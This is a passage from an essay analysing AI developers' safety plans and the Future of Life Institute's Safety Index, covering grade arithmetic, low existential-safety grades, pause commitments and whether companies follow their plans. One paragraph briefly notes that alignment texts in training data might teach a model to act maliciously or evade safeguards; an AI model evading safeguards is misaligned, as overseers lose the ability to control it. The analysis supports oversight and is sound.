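The institute averages six domain scores to get an overall score, which is 2.66 for Anthropic (C+) and 2.28 for OpenAI (C). If it added a seventh domain for social and structural risks, and all nine companies scored zero on it, every overall score would fall by a seventh. Anthropic would drop to 2.28, which is currently a C, and OpenAI to 1.95. The ranking would stay the same, but the lower scores would be important to readers who want to know whether any company is safe enough, rather than only which is safest.

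The Index already shows that grading can expose a weakness companies share. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that may exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. All the companies can receive low grades because reviewers apply absolute standards instead of grading companies against one another.

The Future of Life Institute also criticises some developers for leaving problems to others. It describes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" when the danger is existential, and tells Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to do more safety research of their own. It criticises American and British laboratories too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing AI under some conditions, but none had promised to move first,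 and their proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause. One of the institute's indicators tracks each company's actions on AI safety laws, so it can show when a developer leaves a problem to legislators and then lobbies against their solution.

The institute admits that its grades for current harms probably understate their scope, and it plans to widen them. By Mowshowitz's reasoning, this is the right way to handle a limitation. But the admission is in the methods section, while the grades are on the first page of the summary. A hurried reader could miss the admission as easily as journalists missed Google DeepMind's exclusions.

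### Readers who doubt that companies will follow their plans

Some specialists give the documents little weight, regardless of what they cover. Soares welcomed many of OpenAI's phrases but wrote that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words", and did not think the company was on track to live up to those words. Matuschak quotes Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, who thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders and that without such trust the company was just another competitor in an arms race. The Safety Index calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice, after finding that several companies' reassuring messages did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

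A company can also fall short of its plan without acting in bad faith. When Wiblin asked what Google DeepMind was committing to do, Shah preferred "planning to do". In the interview highlights Wiblin published, Shah explains that firm commitments can hold a company to outdated ideas. A few years ago, for example, researchers wanted to train models on more texts about alignment so that the models could help with it. Now many would rather remove those texts, which might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or to evade safeguards. Shah also warns that a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time.

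The less readers trust a company to carry out its plans, the less difference they should expect between a risk that is in scope and one that is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan against misuse would prevent 60 per cent of the harm if the company carried it out. A reader who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that should expect the plan to prevent 30 per cent of the harm, and a reader who puts the chance at 10 per cent should expect 6 per cent. Both readers should expect zero for structural risks, because there is no plan to carry out.

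A document's stated scope can still help such a reader decide what others need to do. A company has an obvious reason to exaggerate its plans but less reason to invent a gap in them, so an exclusion is easier to believe than a promise. An exclusion may still be partly self-interested, because a company may hope to avoid blame later for a problem it declared out of scope. It also doesn't prove that the company will do nothing about the problem, since Google DeepMind researchers later published proposals for the risks of interacting agents. But a legislator who doubts that Google DeepMind will carry out even its plan for misuse has no reason to wait for it to solve a problem it has left to governments.
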